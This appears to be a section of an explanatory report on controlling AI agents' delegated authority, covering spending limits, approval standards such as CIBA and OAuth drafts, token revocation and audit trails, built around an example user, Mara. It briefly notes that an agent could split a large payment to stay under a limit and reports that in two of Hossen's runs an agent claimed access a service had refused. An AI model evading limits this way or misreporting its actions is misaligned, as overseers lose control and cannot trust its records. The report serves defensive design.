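A developer can reduce the number of approval prompts without removing them all. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan at once, and notes that Codex can work freely inside its sandbox and ask only when it needs to go outside. Mara could let the agent make payments of up to €500 to known suppliers without asking, and require it to ask about anything larger. The limit must also cover the total over a day or a week, or the agent could split €2,400 into five payments of €480.

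That would leave Mara with a few large or unusual payments to decide on, and she is more likely to read those requests than a hundred routine ones. The evidence for using fixed limits for routine work is stronger than the evidence for relying on approvals to catch mistakes.

### Standards for delegated authority

An approval in Slack can control an action at a bank or file store only if the companies involved share standards. South wrote the October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet standards, including OAuth, and NIST sets standards for the US government.

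| Work | Organisation | Status | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) | OpenID Foundation | Published | Asks for approval on the person's own device |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF | Published in 2023 | Adds details such as an amount and a payee to an OAuth request |
| OAuth for AI agents on behalf of users | Proposal to the IETF | Draft in October 2025 | Names both the user and the agent |
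| Agent Authorization Envelope | Proposal to the IETF | Draft in September 2026 | Sets out an agent's limits in a form software can check |
| Guide to attribute-based access control | NIST | Published in 2014 | Separates the software that decides on access from the software that enforces it |

CIBA already covers part of Mara's case. The agent could request approval on her phone and do other work while it waits. The drafts are only proposals. The NIST guide is much older than today's agents, but its division of work still suits them. An OpenID Foundation group is developing a common way for the two kinds of software to communicate.

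Standards for identifying programs are further along than standards for confirming approvals. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that Block already uses a combination of identity standards in production. They let a service verify which agent is calling, but not whether a particular person approved a payment. OAuth was designed for software acting for one person. In October 2025, South found no widely used protocol for an agent shared by a channel, so each company has had to invent its own rules for whose approval counts.

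### Withdrawing permission and tracing actions

If Mara changes her mind after approving something, cancelling the agent's token stops new requests that depend on it, but the agent may already have passed some of its authority to another agent. South explains that some tokens let their holder create a more limited copy without contacting the service that issued the original. There is no reliable way to cancel all such copies at once, which is another reason to limit how often each can be used.

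South also distinguishes cancelling a token from removing the agent's identity. An agent that keeps its registration may be able to get a new token. A company that suspects an attacker has taken over an agent should therefore remove its account from every connected service. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify others of such changes, but only if the services support it.

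Research has paid little attention to withdrawing permissions. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Owners of OpenClaw agents have to stop current runs and scheduled tasks separately.

The record of the printer's payment needs to name both Mara and the agent so that an investigator can later find out who was responsible. South recommends tokens that contain both identities, so that the payment doesn't appear in the bank's log as if Mara had sent it herself. The record should also show who approved the payment, since that may not be the person who requested it.

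An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a verifiable record of approval. In two of Hossen's runs, the agent reported approving access that the service had refused. In their audit, Kodathala and colleagues found no program that produced a signed approval an outsider could verify. Most stored a yes or no that anyone with access to the records could change.

A passkey signature is stronger evidence, because the bank can verify it without being able to forge it. It proves that Mara's device signed that particular payment, but not that the screen showed her the right details. Detailed records also create a privacy risk. South warns that the information that lets an investigator trace an action could let companies follow a person's activity across many services.
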